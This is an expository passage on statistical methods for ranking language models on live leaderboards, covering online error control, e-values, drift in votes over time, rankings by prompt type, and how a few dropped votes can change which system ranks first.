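Most of the methods so far assume a fixed list of systems and a steady source of test items or votes. *Rank Confidence Sequences*, for example, requires the evaluator to fix the list in advance and to draw items from one source or run a fixed set in random order. A live leaderboard meets neither condition, because new systems keep joining and the voters and their prompts change from month to month.

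### A budget for systems that have not arrived

Suppose a leaderboard starts the year with 20 systems and adds one each week. The first new system adds 20 pairs to compare and the last adds 71, so the total grows from 190 pairs to 2,556 by the end of the year.

The operator could recompute the Bonferroni correction every week for the current number of pairs. But if the stricter cutoff also applies to old pairs, the operator will have to withdraw some earlier claims, although nothing about those systems has changed. If the earlier claims stand, the original pairs already use the whole 5% allowed for the family-wise error rate, and pairs that include newer systems raise the upper bound on that rate to 17.6% by the end of the year.

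Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review methods for hypotheses that arrive one at a time, when nobody knows how many will follow. The simplest is alpha-spending, which divides the 5% in advance among all present and future tests. The number of tests can be unlimited, as long as their shares add up to no more than 5%. Like the Bonferroni correction, alpha-spending works however the tests depend on one another (*Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics*, 2024).

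The next table compares two such budgets. The one-year budget gives all 2,556 pairs an equal share. The open-ended budget gives half of the 5% to the original pairs and 1/(t(t+1)) of the other half to week t. The weekly fractions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to one. This budget divides each week's share equally among that week's new pairs.

| Pairs | Number | Cutoff for z, one-year budget | Cutoff for z, open-ended budget | Items needed with the open-ended budget, relative to one test |
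|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 4.27 | 3.82 | 2.8 |
| New in week 1 | 20 | 4.27 | 3.42 | 2.3 |
| New in week 10 | 29 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 3.6 |
| New in week 26 | 45 | 4.27 | 4.94 | 4.3 |
| New in week 52 | 71 | 4.27 | 5.28 | 4.8 |

The one-year budget requires 3.3 times as many items as a single test throughout the year, and none of it remains for week 53. An operator could start a new 5% budget each year, and the guarantee would then apply to each year separately.

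*Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes "alpha-death", the main weakness of alpha-spending, in which the shares eventually become so small that almost no test can succeed. The shares shrink slowly in this example, and a pair that arrives in week 52 needs only 1.7 times as many items as an original pair. Alpha-death is a bigger problem if each newcomer gets a fixed amount of data, because the operator can't collect more votes to make up for a stricter cutoff.

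The cutoffs in the table are valid for one planned test of each pair. A live leaderboard can instead run an e-process for each pair and certify a difference when the e-process reaches one divided by that pair's share of the error budget. If one system wins 60% of battles against the other, certification takes an average of about 480 direct votes for an original pair and about 820 for a pair from week 52.

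Testing each newcomer only against the ten systems that lead when it arrives would reduce the 820 to about 730. This is valid for battles because the votes come after the operator has chosen the opponents. On a fixed benchmark, the leaders may have ranked high through luck on the same items, so the newcomer's comparisons would need new items.

### Online control of false discoveries

Controlling the false discovery rate allows an error budget that refills after each discovery. Foster and Stine introduced this approach, called alpha-investing, in 2008, and Yang and colleagues use a budget of this kind for a series of bandits. Each discovery adds to the number of claims made, so slightly more of them can be wrong. As long as discoveries continue, the cutoffs need not keep getting stricter.

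Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, prove that a broad class of these rules controls the false discovery rate if the p-values of true null hypotheses are independent of all the others. Comparisons that share a newcomer aren't independent. Robertson and colleagues discuss a similar problem in medical platform trials, where new drugs join over several years and share a control group. Javanmard and Montanari also give conditions under which the rules work with dependent p-values, but an operator would have to check that those conditions hold.

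Refilling also makes the protection from controlling the false discovery rate more uneven. A strong newcomer easily beats dozens of weak systems, and those discoveries allow riskier claims about its closest rivals.

An alternative is to control the family-wise error rate with a more efficient spending rule. In the experiments reported in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019), ADDIS-Spending was the most promising improvement on alpha-spending. It saves budget by adapting to the p-values seen so far, but the standard guarantee for adaptive spending again relies on independence. Plain alpha-spending is less powerful but safer for a leaderboard.

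### Why online closed testing needs e-values

Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*, study procedures that give a lower bound on how many null hypotheses are false in any group a user chooses. The bounds for all groups must be right together, at all times, with 95% probability. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure always gives bounds at least as high and sometimes gives higher ones. The argument has three steps:

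1. Closed testing, which tests every combination of hypotheses, can match or improve any procedure whose bounds for different groups are consistent with one another.
2. A bound published after five hypotheses must still hold after 50, so the procedure can't take back a rejection when more hypotheses arrive. If every hypothesis in a combination is true, the probability of ever rejecting that combination must therefore be at most 5%. This makes the test anytime-valid, with arriving hypotheses in place of arriving votes.
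3. Suppose the null hypothesis is true. After each result, take the probability that the test will ever reject, given the data so far, and divide it by the same probability at the start. This ratio starts at one and stays at one on average. When the test rejects, the top is one and the bottom is at most 5%, so the ratio is at least 20. The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, and a threshold of 20 catches every rejection.

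Even a procedure built entirely from p-values therefore contains such a betting game implicitly.

The theorem doesn't cover inconsistent procedures, some of which are admissible. Suppose two independent p-values arrive in turn, 4% and then 1%. Holm's method would reject both hypotheses, but an online procedure has only the first p-value when it sets its bound for the first hypothesis. After the second arrives, it could report that both hypotheses are false while its bound for the first alone stays at zero. Fischer and Ramdas set such procedures aside because the results are hard to interpret.

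The theorem also assumes that the bound for a group uses only data available when the group's last hypothesis arrived. A leaderboard keeps collecting votes on old pairs and can revisit them, so the theorem doesn't show that every valid leaderboard must use e-values.

The approach can give useful results when no single comparison is certain. Suppose five newcomers arrive in turn and each plays the same incumbent with fresh votes. The null hypothesis in each case is that the newcomer is no better. Fischer and Ramdas give an example with e-values of 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14:

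- After two tests, the product is 5 × 4 = 20, so at least one of the first two newcomers is better than the incumbent. The method then sets aside the largest e-value, 5.
- After five tests, the product of the others is 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 14 = 22.4, so at least two of the five are better.

No single e-value reaches 20, let alone the 100 that a Bonferroni correction would require. The method doesn't identify which two systems are better, but the bound of two also holds for the first, second and fifth newcomers alone. Multiplying the e-values is valid here because each test uses fresh votes.

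### Votes from different months

None of these budgets helps if the votes start to measure something different. Voters may bring new kinds of prompts, and a provider may update a system without changing its name. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai ranked ten systems using a data set of about 140,000 Arena votes. On complex coding prompts, Qwen-Max came second and Grok-4 last. On creative prompts, Grok-4 came first and Qwen-Max ninth. A combined ranking can therefore change when the share of coding prompts changes, even if the systems stay the same.

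Adaptive sampling makes this worse when a new system gets most of its votes in one period. Suppose a newcomer beats an incumbent in 60% of battles on coding prompts and 38% on all others. Coding makes up 70% of prompts in the launch month and 50% in each of the other eleven months. The newcomer wins 53.4% of battles in the launch month and 49% in each later month. The table shows the expected result after 10,000 direct votes over the year.

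| Votes in the launch month | Newcomer's overall win rate | z |
|---|---|---|
| 833, the same as every other month | 49.4% | −1.3 |
| 9,000 | 53.0% | 5.9 |

Because most of its votes were cast in its launch month, the newcomer has a highly significant lead over a system that is slightly better across the year. A sampling rule that favours leaders can prolong such errors, because a system launched in a month when voters are less favourable to it ranks low and then gets few later votes to correct its score.

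Inverse-probability weighting can recover the average for the year if the pair had a known, positive probability of selection in every month. But the 1,000 later votes must represent eleven of the twelve months, so the standard error rises from 0.5 points to about 1.45, the same as with about 1,200 evenly spread votes. Weighting can't make up for the lack of votes from before the newcomer joined.

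An e-process doesn't solve the problem either. With the best stake, a gambler's wealth would pass 20 after about 1,300 votes in the launch month, and the comparison would stay certified even after the newcomer fell behind. The bets are unprofitable on average only if the newcomer wins at most half its battles in every period. The certificate therefore shows that the newcomer was better at some point, but it may not be better now.

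In a direct battle, both systems answer the same prompt for the same voter. But Bradley–Terry scores also compare systems indirectly, through their battles with other systems, so they can mix votes from different months. If one newcomer gets its votes when coding prompts are popular and another when creative writing prompts are, their scores reflect the difference between the months as if it were a difference between the systems.

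An operator can reduce these problems by using only votes from a common period, weighting them to match a stated mix of prompts, and listing each updated version as a new system. But a common period leaves fewer votes, weighting corrects only for prompt types that the operator records, and new versions add comparisons to the family of tests. Some statistical models let scores change over time, but Avelar Menendez and colleagues note that this work mainly estimates scores and doesn't measure the uncertainty in the ranks.

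### Separate rankings for prompts and tasks

Publishing a ranking for each type of prompt makes it clearer what each ranking measures, but it increases the number of comparisons. With 30 systems and ten tasks, the number of pairs rises from 435 to 4,350, though the Bonferroni cutoff for z rises only from 3.86 to 4.39. Splitting the votes matters more, because each task gets a tenth of them on average, which makes its standard errors about 3.2 times as large. Two recent methods reduce this loss of precision by sharing information between prompts or tasks.

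Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each system's Bradley–Terry score depend on features of the prompt, such as its length or category:

$$\theta_i(x)=\beta_{0i}+x^\top\beta_i$$

x lists the features, β₀ᵢ is the system's score when they are all zero, and βᵢ measures how much each feature raises or lowers that score. For a given x, the method estimates the score gap between every pair of systems and then builds rank sets as Mogstad and colleagues do.

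The resulting rank sets hold simultaneously for all systems, but only for that one prompt type. The published tables for ten systems in ten categories use marginal sets, so up to five of the 100 sets could be wrong on average. To cover all ten categories together, an operator could compute simultaneous sets for each category at an error level of 0.5%.

The guarantee is approximate and requires comparisons that link all the systems, enough variety in the prompts, and a correct formula for the effect of each feature. The proof doesn't cover cases where the operator chooses pairs based on earlier votes. There may also be too little data on unusual prompts. In an example with five older systems, GPT-4-1106 clearly ranked first for prompts shorter than 240 tokens (words or parts of words). For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, any of the five systems could have held any rank.

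Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, instead assume that a few shared abilities explain every system's scores on all tasks. If a system is strong in reasoning, for example, votes on mathematics help to estimate its score on coding. To control the error rate, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the gaps between systems on each task, correct them for bias from the shared model, and record each vote's contribution to every gap.
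2. Draw one random number per vote and multiply all of that vote's contributions by it. Record the largest resulting error, in standard errors, across the chosen gaps.
3. Repeat many times and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cutoff.

Using the same random number for all of a vote's contributions preserves the correlations between gaps. The user chooses which statements the guarantee covers. With 30 systems and ten tasks, one system's rank on one task depends on 29 gaps, and its ranks on all ten depend on 290.

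Li and colleagues tested the method on 81,150 Arena votes by asking whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top ten on each of ten tasks. It gave a definite answer in 87% of cases, compared with 61% when they fitted each task separately. The rank sets contained the reference rank 95.8% of the time on average across the tasks. This doesn't confirm 95% simultaneous coverage, because up to 42% of runs could have contained an error on at least one of the ten tasks. The reference ranks were also estimates, from separate fits to the full data.

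Sharing helps most when votes are scarce. With 2% of the votes, the method got an average of 58% of the places in a task's top five wrong, compared with 65% for separate fits. With half the votes, separate fits did slightly better, with 20% wrong against 22%.

The theory requires independent votes, known selection probabilities, and a similar amount of data on every task and pair. The researchers say that an analyst could estimate unknown probabilities, though this would add some error. Still, a rule that concentrates votes on new or leading systems would break these assumptions.

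### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on a handful of particular votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated each vote's influence to find those whose removal would do most to reverse the order of two systems. They then removed those votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry scores. They confirmed every reversal they report by refitting, though their search may miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the order.

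In a Chatbot Arena data set of 57,477 votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two votes changed which system ranked first. Both were losses by the second-placed system, GPT-4-1106-preview, to systems ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these affect the scores most. If the model gives a system a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its score about 19 times as far as a win.

The next table also gives results for ranks based on whether 95% intervals overlap, where several systems can share first place.

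| Data | Votes | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change which systems share first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

MT-bench was more stable, perhaps because expert judges compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But it had only six systems, and wider gaps between them may explain part of the difference.

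The two-vote result is less alarming than it looks, because systems that swap places after the loss of two votes in 57,477 are nearly tied, and a valid test would almost certainly not have certified either as better. In the 29-vote result, another system joined the group in first place because an interval that had barely missed overlapping began to overlap, and any cutoff produces borderline cases like this.

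Even a clearly significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A wins 51% of a million direct battles against B. The z-score is 20, yet removing 20,001 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, puts B ahead. With 10,000 battles and the same win rate, the z-score is only 2, but the share is still about 2%. At a given win rate, more votes narrow the confidence interval but leave this share almost unchanged.

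A confidence interval doesn't rule out a reversal from removing two votes, because it allows only for chance. Losing votes at random removes wins for both systems, so it rarely changes the order much. When Huang and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 runs. The two-vote reversal required removing exactly the votes that hurt one system most, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

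Real changes in the votes may not be random, however. Bots and organized supporters can favour one system, and a site can lose one group of voters. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed the underlying method for economics and found that removing less than 1% of the data could overturn several published results. They advise against discarding such results, but recommend more caution in applying them to slightly different populations, which on a leaderboard would include next month's voters.

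An operator who finds a few decisive votes will want to know whether they are suspicious or normal for a close race. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) offers a test of whether the most influential group of observations has more influence than chance would explain, allowing for the search through all possible groups. The paper illustrates the test on linear regression, so an operator would first have to adapt it to Bradley–Terry scores.
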